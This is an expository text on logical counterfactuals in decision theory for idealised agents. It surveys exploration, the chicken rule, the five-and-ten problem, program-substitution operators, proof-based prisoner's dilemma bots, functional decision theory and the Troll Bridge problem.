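Garrabrant replied that this goes beyond uncertainty to *exploration*, which means taking an act with a small probability whatever its estimated value. The agent will sometimes take the $10 even though it thinks it shouldn't. That is fine when the worst outcome is taking the wrong banknote, but an agent that keeps exploring will sooner or later do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

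Gurkenglas answered that ε can be infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number. The real agent then never takes the disfavoured act, and only a simulated copy does. The copy can infer that it must be hypothetical, because it has just done something of infinitesimal probability. Gurkenglas thinks it should carry on anyway, to help the agent simulating it.

The agent should not adopt the copy's belief, which is true of the copy but would be false of the agent. But the agent can use the explanation behind that belief. The copy took the $10 because a random process selected that action, so the act is no evidence of what the copy judged best. This removes the professor's reason for thinking well of the act. The copy's next action also affects what the agent can learn. If the copy concluded that nothing matters in a simulation and threw the $10 away, the agent would learn how a copy behaves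 when it thinks it is imaginary, but nothing about the value of $10.

According to Garrabrant, the proposal amounts to giving the agent private random bits that affect nothing except its own act. Supposing that the bits come out a certain way is then like intervening directly on the act. He concludes that a true source of randomness lets the agent follow CDT. The method fails if the environment can also see the simulated worlds, because it could then reward or punish the real agent for what its copies do.

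He also objects to the assumption of linearity. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and here the agent wins if the choices match. Its opponent is Omega, the usual name on the forum for a powerful predictor. Omega can foresee the probability *p* with which the agent will choose heads, but not the choice itself. It picks heads if *p* is below one half and tails otherwise, so the agent wins with probability

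min(*p*, 1 − *p*),

the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The agent is sure to lose if it always chooses heads or always chooses tails. A straight line through these two results would give every mixture a value of zero, although an even mixture wins half the time.

Gurkenglas proposed treating "choose heads with probability *p*" as a separate act for each value of *p*, which leads the agent to choose heads with probability one half. Garrabrant agreed that this is the right way to think about the game. But the agent must first know that it is in a game where the probability itself matters. That requires knowing how far its choice determines Omega's prediction, which is part of what it needed counterfactuals to work out. It also can't learn this from its own behaviour. If it proves that *p* is one half and that its payoff is 7.5, it knows the payoff only at that value of *p* and can't infer the payoff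 at others.

His last example gives the agent a twin with the same source code and the same choice. If they choose differently, a consistency checker ensures that both get nothing. The agent can prove that they act alike, which gives a payoff of 5 + 5*p*. By Löb's theorem, it may also be able to prove that the twin takes the $5. Its payoff would then be 5 if it took the $5 and 0 if it took the $10, or 5 − 5*p*. Garrabrant supposes that an agent with two conflicting answers defaults to the $5, so a proof that the twin takes the $5 would lead the twin to take it, as the Löbian argument requires. The agent's policy of always leaving itself a chance of doing otherwise doesn't help, because the damaging proof is about the twin.

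Gurkenglas replied that the twin explores too, so the agent cannot prove that they act alike. If both favour the $10 and explore independently, each expects

(1 − ε)² × 10 + ε² × 5,

which is almost 10. The sum is correct, but it supports Garrabrant's point about linearity. If both twins take the $10 with probability *p*, each expects 10*p*² + 5(1 − *p*)², which is a curve. The reply also leaves open whether Löb's theorem could establish that both twins favour the $5. The exchange ends there.

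An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from successful exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft, so stealing looks like the better choice. An agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job. The exploring copy and the agent with a policy of stealing both steal, but the interviewer treats them differently because they come to steal in different ways.

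One can turn the demand for realistic suppositions into a test by having the agent state, for each act, how likely each payoff would be if it took that act. The agent then usually takes the act with the highest expected payoff and occasionally explores. Only its statement about the act it takes, called its "factual counterfactual", can be compared with what happens. The agent's score depends on the accuracy of that statement and on its payoff. An agent that takes the $5 and expects nothing from the $10 is accurate until it explores and receives $10 after predicting it would get nothing.

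The test is hard to apply when the agent receives an observation that reveals whether it is about to explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can give every act a positive probability and condition in the usual way, but it loses any other information the observation contained. If it uses the observation when it is not about to explore, it learns that it will not explore, so every act but one has probability zero and it faces the original problem again. The test identifies good suppositions but does not show how to make them. Some researchers also dislike its reliance on exploration. A gambler who tries an unfamiliar slot machine can use the result next time, but an agent that chooses only once gains nothing from a random act except a well-defined calculation.

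### The chicken rule

Demski and Garrabrant say that exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The *chicken rule*, also called playing chicken with the universe, applies this idea to proofs. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take a particular act. If it finds one, it takes that act at once.

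Vladimir Nesov came up with the chicken rule, and Slepnev's post uses it to prove that an agent will take one box in Newcomb's problem. They were working on updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the policy that looked best before any observation. The rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent's formal system proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". It can also prove "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10", which follows from the code of U. The payoff cannot be both 0 and 10, so the system can prove that the agent does not take 10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take 10, so the system has proved something false. This cannot happen if the system is sound, meaning it proves only truths. A sound system can therefore prove only the real payoffs, and the agent takes the $10.

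Benson-Tilsen's optimistic search has the same effect, because an agent that expects the best possible payoff from any act it has ruled out will take such an act. In a related design, the agent first looks for a proof that some act yields the best payoff, then tries successively lower payoffs. Demski thinks this design handles the five-and-ten problem well, although it fails in Troll Bridge.

A reader who posts as Shmi found the rule baffling, arguing that an agent whose algorithm leads it to take the $10 cannot do anything else, so if its analysis indicates otherwise, it needs a better analysis. Nesov answered that an agent doesn't know in advance whether its situation is real or a supposition that will turn out to be impossible. If it finds a proof that it takes the $5, it can take the $10 and so show that the situation in which it found the proof was never real. Nesov's agent and the copy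 that notices it is exploring both allow that they may be hypothetical, but the copy behaves normally to make the supposition informative, while Nesov's agent contradicts the proof to make the supposition impossible.

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing, although he proves that nothing else guarantees success in his model. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also harder to apply to probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any act to which it assigns probability zero may only raise the probability of such acts to an infinitesimal.

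Another objection is that the chicken rule checks only for proofs about the agent's choice, and the agent can learn too much by reasoning about a correlate of that choice. Suppose that just before choosing, the agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other. A brain scan shows that it will picture a 5. If it took the $10, it would also picture a 10, which is impossible, and any payoff for the $10 follows from this contradiction. The same problem arises with a reliable predictor instead of a scan, when the agent proves that the predictor expects the $5 and that the predictor would expect the $10 if the agent took the $10.

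This objection does not work against Slepnev's agent, whose oracle reports everything that follows from its assumptions. If taking the $10 leads to a contradiction, the oracle reports that the agent does not take the $10. The agent then takes it, so one of the assumptions about the scan must have been false. But the objection does work against real programs, which have no oracle and find only some of the consequences of what they know. In Garrabrant's example, a theorem prover that searches at random fails to prove "I take 5", but does prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The second statement is enough to complete the loop, and a rule that looks for the first won't detect it.

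A variant of the problem defeats the chicken rule even with an oracle. Suppose the $10 bill is worthless if the agent's formal system can prove that the agent will not take it, and is worth $10 otherwise. Because the system is sound and the agent follows the chicken rule, no such proof exists, and the bill is worth $10. The agent still takes the $5. Let R be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, the system can prove that the agent will not". If R is provable, the system can also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent then ranks the $10 below the $5 and will take the $10 only if the chicken rule forces it to, which is what R states. So if R is provable, R is true, and by Löb's theorem R is provable.

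In this variant, the universe responds to what can be proved about the agent as well as to what the agent does. Benson-Tilsen's guarantee excludes such universes, but predictors often work by reasoning about an agent's code. The chicken rule makes it consistent to suppose that the agent takes the $10, but here the imagined copy takes it only because it has proved that it won't. The copy has not judged the $10 best, and the same proof makes the bill worthless.

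## A copy whose choice is fixed in advance

Under the chicken rule, the imagined copy can take the $10 for a perverse reason. The forum post that introduced the professor proposes using a copy that needs no reason for its choice. To evaluate an option, the agent writes a second program that resembles the agent except that it always chooses that option in the decision at hand. The agent then works out what would happen if this program were in the agent's place.

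The post calls the function that writes this program CounterfactuallyDoing. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
CounterfactuallyDoing(old, s, choice):
    return the program "new", where new(self, situation) is:
        if situation = s:  return choice
        otherwise:         return old(new, situation)
```

Every agent in this scheme takes two inputs, an identifier for the decision it faces and a pointer to the program its code belongs to. Normally the pointer points to the agent itself. In the last line, the new program runs the old code but passes it a pointer to the new program. When the old code reasons about "itself", it therefore reasons about a program whose choice in *s* is already fixed.

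In the five-and-ten problem, the agent builds two programs, Five and Ten, which always take the $5 and the $10 respectively. The universe U now takes a program as its input and pays out according to what that program does. Demski and Garrabrant's agent looked for a proof about what would follow if it took each bill. The new agent looks for a proof of

U(Five) = x and U(Ten) = y

with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 if it doesn't.

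Running the two programs shows that U(Five) is 5 and U(Ten) is 10. A consistent formal system that proves these values cannot prove any others, so the agent finds no proof that favours the $5 and takes the $10. The Löbian argument needs the step "if S has a proof, S is true", which fails for the counterpart of S here, "U(Five) = 5 and U(Ten) = 0". A proof of this statement would make the agent take the $5, but Ten would still take the $10 and receive $10, so the agent's choice would not make the statement true.

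Benson-Tilsen's simpler agent, which substitutes other programs for itself when it studies the universe, would get the same result. The operator adds the pointer, which makes a difference only when the agent has more than one choice to make.

### A game with two choices

The post illustrates the pointer with a two-stage game. The agent first names an amount, $5 or $10, and then picks an amount. If the two match, it receives that amount, and otherwise it gets nothing.

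At the first stage, the agent compares a copy that names 5 with a copy that names 10. The copy that names 5 runs the agent's ordinary code at the second stage, with a pointer to itself, so it compares two further copies that both name 5. One of them picks 5 and gets $5, while the other picks 10 and gets nothing. The copy finds a proof that picking 5 pays more, so it picks 5. In the same way, the copy that names 10 picks 10. Naming 10 is therefore better, so the agent names 10, picks 10 and collects $10.

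The agent reaches the right answer but may be unable to prove it right. The copy that names 10 does so because it finds no proof in favour of picking 5. To rule out such a proof, the agent would have to prove its own formal system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents, as it did in the five-and-ten problem. If the copy's search has a time limit, the agent could in principle follow it to the end, but a full record of the search would be far longer than any proof the agent has time to examine. Unless the formal system offers some shortcut, the agent never learns what naming 10 is worth, and it names 10 because that is its code's default.

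When the default is reversed, the gap leads the agent to the smaller payoff. Suppose the agent chooses 10 only if it can prove that 10 pays more, and otherwise chooses 5. It can prove that naming 10 leads to $10, because the copy that names 10 acts on a proof. But the copy that names 5 picks 5 only by default, so the agent cannot prove what naming 5 leads to. Since it needs both values to compare them, it falls back on 5 at both stages and ends up with $5. The post's prediction that any reasonable way of setting up the search produces sensible behaviour in this game is therefore too optimistic.

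The agent does better if it stops at the first proof that compares the two options, whichever option the proof favours. Each copy then acts on a proof it has found, and an agent with enough time can check this by retracing the search up to that proof. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, warn that the proofs an agent needs may not exist when other agents are searching for proofs about it. In the two-stage game, the agent's own copies are enough to cause this problem.

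### What the copy believes

The program Ten has a line of code that returns 10 without weighing the $5 against the $10, so the agent cannot infer from Ten's choice that Ten judged the $10 best. This blocks the third step of the five-step argument. The professor's copy is programmed to slash the tyres on that particular morning, whatever it has perceived, so its act is no evidence of an emergency, just as it would be no evidence if an intervention had caused it.

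Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, had already described a mistake like the professor's. An agent who could have a $100 bill supposes that she takes a $1 bill instead, and infers that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares call the scenario an agent constructs for each act a hypothetical. They regard it as a tool the agent makes out of its beliefs, like notes on scratch paper, and not as a belief itself. On this view, the appearance of an opinion in a hypothetical does not give the agent a reason to hold it.

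The operator leaves the copy with some of its opinions. In the two-stage game, the copy that names 5 goes on to judge, correctly, that picking 5 is best. The agent should use this judgement to predict the copy's behaviour, since it shows that naming 5 leads to $5. It should not take the judgement as advice, because an agent that has named 10 would get nothing by picking 5.

### Whether the operator is causal decision theory

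One commenter agreed that the operator solves the five-and-ten problem but objected that it is basically CDT, because fixing the choice is an intervention on the act. If so, it might fail on the harder problems that led people to study proof-based agents. The commenter's examples include the absent-minded driver, who passes two junctions that look the same to him, and a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent. The post's author replied that the operator should be compatible with any decision theory.

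The objection is right about five-and-ten. But an intervention in CDT changes one event, while the operator changes a program, which affects everything the program does in the chosen situation. If the driver's program fixes its response to a junction, it gives the same response at both junctions.

The difference shows up in the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players are identical programs. An agent that follows CDT holds the other player's probability of cooperating fixed at some value *p*, so it expects

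2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from defecting.

It defects, and so does its twin. An agent that uses the operator may cooperate, depending on how the universe program U is written. If U runs the program it receives in both seats, two cooperating copies get 2 each and two defecting copies get 1 each, so the agent cooperates. If U stores a separate copy of the agent's code in the second seat, the operator replaces only the first player, so the agent defects.

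The operator can differ from an intervention even about the agent's own past. Suppose the agent has named 10 in the two-stage game and wonders what would happen if it now picked 5. Under an intervention, it would get nothing. Under the operator, it would get $5, because a copy that is bound to pick 5 foresees this through its pointer and names 5 to match. That forecast is wrong for an agent that has already named 10. The error is harmless here only because picking 10 still pays more.

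### Opponents that read the source code

The post's author found a case in which the operator leads to a worse result. The agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that can read the agent's source code and cooperates only if doing so is what gets the other player to cooperate. A copy that always cooperates would do so anyway, so the program defects and the copy gets 0. A copy that defects gets 1. The agent concludes that it should defect, and both players end up with 1. The author calls this a failure to reason, because the agent may have the trait the program checks for but studies only copies that lack it.

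Programs that reason about each other's proofs can do better. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes *FairBot*, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays itself, a proof that FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both players cooperate and get 2. The same theorem causes the agent's failure in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to the outcome both players want.

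Two agents that use the operator and read each other's code both defect. Each agent considers a copy of itself that is bound to cooperate. The opponent would defect against that copy, because it would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so the copy would get 0. A copy bound to defect would get 1, so each agent chooses to defect. The operator removes the circular reasoning that made five-and-ten go wrong, but it also removes the circular reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate.

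The result against other opponents depends on what counts as a "situation". *PrudentBot*, also from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Because of the second condition, it defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. If the agent treats every prisoner's dilemma as the same situation, its cooperating copy behaves like CooperateBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. If the agent treats each opponent as a separate situation, the copy is bound to cooperate only with PrudentBot. Against DefectBot it runs the agent's ordinary code and defects, so it meets both conditions and PrudentBot cooperates with it.

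| Opponent | Payoff to cooperating copy | Payoff to defecting copy | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot, all opponents count as one situation | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| PrudentBot, each opponent is a separate situation | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

To show that FairBot defects against a defecting copy, the agent must show that FairBot finds no proof that the copy cooperates. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, so the agent needs a stronger system that also assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot uses such a system for its second check. An agent that also uses this system, and stops at the first proof that compares its options, can cooperate with FairBot. It can also cooperate with PrudentBot if it treats opponents as separate situations.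 The operator's failure is therefore less general than the post's example suggests, although the agent has to divide up its situations in the right way.

### Treating a commitment like a live decision

The post's author responds to the failure by adding the assumption that other agents should not distinguish between a player that committed in advance and one that is still deciding. This assumption makes no difference when agents cannot see each other's code. When they can, the author argues that a program running the agent's code is not observing the decision as it happens anyway, and that the agent cannot tell from the inside whether it is in a simulation or the real game.

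The author also argues from incentives that a program that defects against committed cooperators discourages anyone from committing to cooperate with it. The author suggests that a better program would cooperate with any player that cooperates with CooperateBot. This program cooperates with copies of itself, but a player that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else would get 3 from it and leave it with 0. FairBot and PrudentBot are safe from such an exploiter as long as their formal systems are sound, because they cooperate only with opponents they have proved will cooperate with them. The author could correctly reply that the exploiter breaks the assumption by treating CooperateBot differently from a program that decides to cooperate, but an agent cannot protect itself by assuming that others will follow a rule they gain from breaking.

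Yudkowsky and Soares think a problem is fair if it responds only to what agents do or are predicted to do, and unfair if it rewards or punishes them for how they decide. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. This supports treating a live cooperator no worse than a committed one. It doesn't show that PrudentBot is unfair to the committed one, since PrudentBot responds to how its opponent would act against DefectBot, not to how the opponent decides.

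Some programs respond to the exact text of their opponent's code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses IsMeBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself and would defect if someone added an irrelevant comment to its opponent's code. An opponent that cooperated only with the agent's exact code would defect against every copy the operator made. The agent would then defect, expecting to get 1, but would get 3.

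Other mistakes harm the agent. Suppose an opponent cooperates with programs that are bound to cooperate and defects against all others. The agent calculates that a cooperating copy gets 2 and a defecting copy gets 1, so it cooperates. The opponent then defects, and the agent gets 0. The opponent loses nothing by cooperating with the copies, because it never has to play them. The agent relied on the copy's experience resembling its own, not on the copy's judgement, since the copy has none. An opponent that can tell the agent from its copy can exploit this.

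The author describes the assumption as quite restrictive, and accepts that a sufficiently alien predictor need not observe it.

### Changing the output of the decision procedure

Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, an agent should instead choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They compare an agent and its twin to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. An agent that follows FDT does not imagine that it could cooperate while its twin defects, just as it does not imagine that the calculators could disagree unless one malfunctioned.

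If V is the value of the outcome, *M* the agent's model of the world and *x* what it has observed, CDT and FDT evaluate an act *a* as follows:

CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), *x*)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(*M*, *x*) = *a*))

Here "do" stands for an intervention, and E for the expected value after it. The intervention is on a physical event in CDT and on the result of a calculation in FDT.

However, a calculation cannot have a different result on the same inputs. If the agent's procedure outputs "defect", then supposing that it outputs "cooperate" is like supposing that the two calculators were right to show some other number. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Classical logic is no help with these, because everything follows from a contradiction, as it did in the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a satisfactory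 account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. In the meantime, they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its procedure's output. They think that working out such a graph from experience is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

They also consider a close variant of the operator, in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. Using a different function is possible, but they reject this variant because a predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the imagined act, the agent must imagine the predictor treating the agent's actual function as though it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

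The operator avoids this difficulty only because U has a slot for the agent's program, and everything in U that depends on the agent does so through that slot. The real world has no such slot, so the agent must work out for itself what depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. They also describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 0) = 1.6 and defecting is worth (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4, but an agent that missed the connection would defect.

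Searching for proofs of the form "if the algorithm outputs *a*, the outcome is *o*" would find these connections automatically, but it can misjudge even a very simple program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always outputs Low. The system can prove that this program does not output Med, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. A search that considers Med before High will therefore report Med as the best option. The operator avoids this error because it would write a new program for each option, but it requires a specification of where to put the new program. The proof search doesn't require this, but it can go wrong when evaluating what would happen if the old program output something new.

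### Who the copy is

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that FDT can often manage without impossible suppositions. When an agent supposes that its algorithm outputs *a*, it might mean that whichever algorithm it is running outputs *a*, which is possible because it could have been running a different one. Or it might mean that the particular function it actually runs outputs *a*, which is impossible if that function outputs something else. Kocurek thinks the first reading is enough for FDT's usual recommendations, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The first reading also suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes their decisions.

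The two readings coincide for an agent that is certain it would run the same function no matter what the function's output was. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*. A person might satisfy it after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, and a program that can read its own source code might satisfy it from the start.

Kocurek's first reading looks very similar to the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Whether the reading works depends on why the predictor or twin agrees with the agent. A predictor that scanned the agent would have found a different function if the agent had been running one, so the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. But a twin in a distant galaxy who arrived at the same function independently would still use it whatever the agent did. To suppose that the twin's choice changes too, the agent must suppose that their shared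 function has a different output.

The readings also differ on whose belief the copy holds. On the first, the copy runs another algorithm, so its judgement is no more the agent's own than a stranger's would be. On the second, the copy is the agent, running the same function on the same inputs. If that function selects whatever it judges best, the copy has judged *a* best, and so has every twin and every accurate simulation. Their agreement is not additional evidence, because they are all running one calculation and the agent has stipulated its result.

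Kocurek also defends the impossible suppositions that remain. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that they break the rules of probability. If an agent supposes that a claim and its negation are both true, each seems to have probability 1, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" may change its meaning within the supposition, while the theorist who assigns the probabilities still uses it in the ordinary way. On this approach, an agent supposes something impossible by reinterpreting its terms so that the sentence comes out true. It could then suppose that its procedure outputs *a* by letting the procedure's name refer to a different program, which brings back something like the operator. Kocurek admits that context must determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, so the agent still needs to know what should change along with its procedure.

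Another proposal on the forum is that the agent should think of its copy as a separate person. A cook who is practically certain that she won't put her hand on a hot stove can still imagine in detail what would happen if she did, and this helps her avoid it. According to the proposal, people imagine such things with the same abilities they use to understand others. Someone setting an alarm, for example, has to guess how sleepy she will be in the morning. An agent that models its copy as a separate person can imagine the copy doing something the agent has ruled out for itself, without contradicting what it knows about its own choice. The proposal's author concedes that it doesn't yet explain how an agent can treat part of its own model as external.

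Even with such an explanation, the agent could make the professor's mistake. If the cook imagines another sensible cook resting a hand on the stove, she may infer that the stove is off. Treating the copy as someone else lets her disagree with it, but she will do so only if she remembers that the imagined cook has not touched the stove or seen anything she hasn't. With the operator, she doesn't need to remember this, since the copy's hand is on the stove only because she put it there.

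## The Troll Bridge problem, where crossing would show that the agent reasons badly

An agent can also go wrong by thinking too poorly of its imagined copy. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, which is unpleasant but safe, or take a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as a flaw in its logic, and otherwise does nothing. An agent with sound logic could therefore cross the bridge safely. But several kinds of agent with sound logic refuse to, because they conclude that a copy of themselves that crossed would have to be reasoning badly.

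Abram Demski described the problem in a forum post from around 2019, *Troll Bridge*, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In the purely logical version, the agent acts on what it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA), and a dumb reason means that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that relied on one could find a proof in favour of anything. Crossing safely is worth 10, crossing when the bridge explodes is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. In simplified form, the agent and the universe look like this:

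```
A():
    for x = 10, then 0, then −10:
        if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = x": return cross
        if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = x":  return stay
    return stay

U():
    if A() = stay:          return 0
    if PA is inconsistent:  return −10
    otherwise:              return 10
```

The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. This design handles the five-and-ten problem, and it implicitly contains the chicken rule, because an agent that proved it would not cross could also prove that crossing has a payoff of 10, and so would cross.

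### The proof

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following reasoning up to step 7:

1. Suppose B has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Then it has proved that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0. (It never gets as far as −10, because it can prove that staying pays 0.)
4. Crossing cannot have two different payoffs, so this proof and the proof of B together prove that the agent does not cross.
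5. From that, PA can prove that crossing pays 10. An agent with such a proof crosses, and PA can prove this too. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.
6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if B has a proof, B is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.
9. The agent can prove that staying pays 0. If PA is consistent, it can prove nothing better about crossing, so it stays.

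The argument depends on the agent's exact decision rule in steps 3, 5 and 9. Step 3 works backwards from the act to the proof that must have led to it, as the professor did, while step 5 works forwards from a proof to an act, as the agent did in the five-and-ten problem.

One reader of Demski's post put the argument more briefly. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

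Another reader objected that the argument fails if the agent's code crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. One can also adapt the troll to treat crossing by default as a dumb reason.

### What the agent makes of its copy

The professor and the agent at the bridge both infer from an act what sort of reasoning produced it, and then judge the act by that reasoning. The professor concluded that slashing his tyres must be a good idea because he thought his imagined copy was wise. The agent thinks its copy's logic is broken, so it concludes that crossing must be a bad idea.

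The copy on the bridge favors crossing because it has a proof that crossing is at least as good as staying. The agent gives this opinion no weight because the copy can also prove the opposite. An agent that had learned from the professor's mistake to distrust its copy's favorable opinion of an action would do no better here, because distrust already keeps the agent off the bridge.

The agent also can't ignore how its copy reasons. Slashed tyres are useless whatever the professor was thinking, but the troll responds to the agent's logic, so the agent needs to know whether that logic is sound. The question is whether supposing that it crosses should change its answer about the logic's soundness.

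Eisenstat thought not. His earlier version of the problem, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. The agent chooses between a risky act, which pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and a safe act, which always pays 5. It takes the risky act only if it can prove that the act pays 10. PA proves that the risky act, if taken, pays 0. Eisenstat calls the crucial step in the argument "causally backwards", because it infers from the act that the proof search succeeded, when the search causes the act. An intervention would cut the link between them, but he adds that logic has no good equivalent of cutting an arrow in a causal graph.

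Eisenstat was attacking a proposed substitute, which *Counterfactual Induction* describes as one of the first attempts to define counterfactuals. It held that Q would follow from P if there is a short proof of "P → Q". Its supporters nicknamed this conjecture the "trolljecture". If Eisenstat's agent searches only for proofs up to some length, PA has a short proof that the risky act pays 0. PA can also prove that the act pays 10, by running the agent and observing that it never takes the act, but this proof is much longer. The conjecture therefore implies that the act would pay 0 because taking it would show that the copy's logic is faulty. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to revive the idea with a different measure of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

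### Agents that weigh the risk

One can excuse the logical agent for staying put, since it acts only on proof and cannot prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a calculated risk. Let *q* be its credence that it would be crossing for a dumb reason. Crossing then has an expected value of

10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q*,

so it should cross if *q* is below one half. Most people who have thought about PA would put the probability of its being inconsistent far lower than that.

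Demski's probabilistic agent gives credence 0 to anything its logic refutes and 1 to anything its logic proves. It crosses if P(cross) = 0, which is the chicken rule again, and stays if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it follows EDT and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that P(cross) = 0.

Suppose again that B is provable. The agent is then certain of B, so crossing has a conditional expected value of −10, which is worse than staying. If it crosses anyway, the only remaining explanation is that P(cross) = 0, which sets off the troll. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is therefore provable, and the agent stays.

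The agent's unconditional credence that its logic is sound makes no difference. It may be almost sure that PA is consistent, but it expects to cross only in cases where its logic has failed, so *q* is 1 on the supposition that it crosses. Demski points out that the agent would refuse to cross even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. With that penalty, an agent that weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross unless it was more than 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion.

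Demski compares this to the woman who thinks a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Inconsistent logic would make both the agent cross and the bridge explode, so an agent that treats crossing as evidence of inconsistent logic doesn't cross. He suggests that proof-based agents make the same mistake as followers of EDT, because both evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

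The tickle defence helped the woman because she could notice her urge to smoke, but it doesn't help the agent here. The agent would need to notice that P(cross) is above zero, which would show that the troll's condition does not hold. However, it has already proved that it will cross only if P(cross) is zero. If it became certain that P(cross) was above zero, it could infer that it would not cross, and its new credence in crossing would be zero. The chicken rule would then make it cross for the reason the troll punishes. Demski has defended EDT against other examples of this kind, but says his defences fail for Troll Bridge.

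The problem arises under more than one description of the troll. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has a positive expected value. A safe crossing is worth 1, and an explosion is worth some negative amount *b*. The agent still refuses to cross, whatever its prior beliefs.

Demski argues that the problem also affects real agents, which do not know everything their beliefs imply, because an agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A critic replied that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a system that can prove only finitely many things, but versions of the theorem exist for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses one to show that two copies of a program like FairBot still cooperate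 when each searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided that length is large enough. This result concerns cooperation, not bridges, but it shows that a limit on proof length does not by itself prevent a Löbian argument. In Eisenstat's example with a limited search, the length of the damaging proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit, so the proof easily fits within a large limit.

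### Learning from safe crossings

Letting the agent cross a few times to see that nothing happens does not help in Demski's version of the problem, where the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes explores at random. The troll punishes exploration too, because an exploring agent crosses for some reason other than that crossing is a good idea. If the agent could prove that crossing was bad, it would cross only when exploring or when its logic had failed, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. The Löbian argument therefore still works.

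*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that could learn in this way. It assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time, using a kind of market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on which statements are true. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) sketches a proof that an agent based on this algorithm eventually refuses to cross except when exploring. The agent may cross safely for a long time and learn that crossing has good results, but it stops once it finds the Löbian proof.

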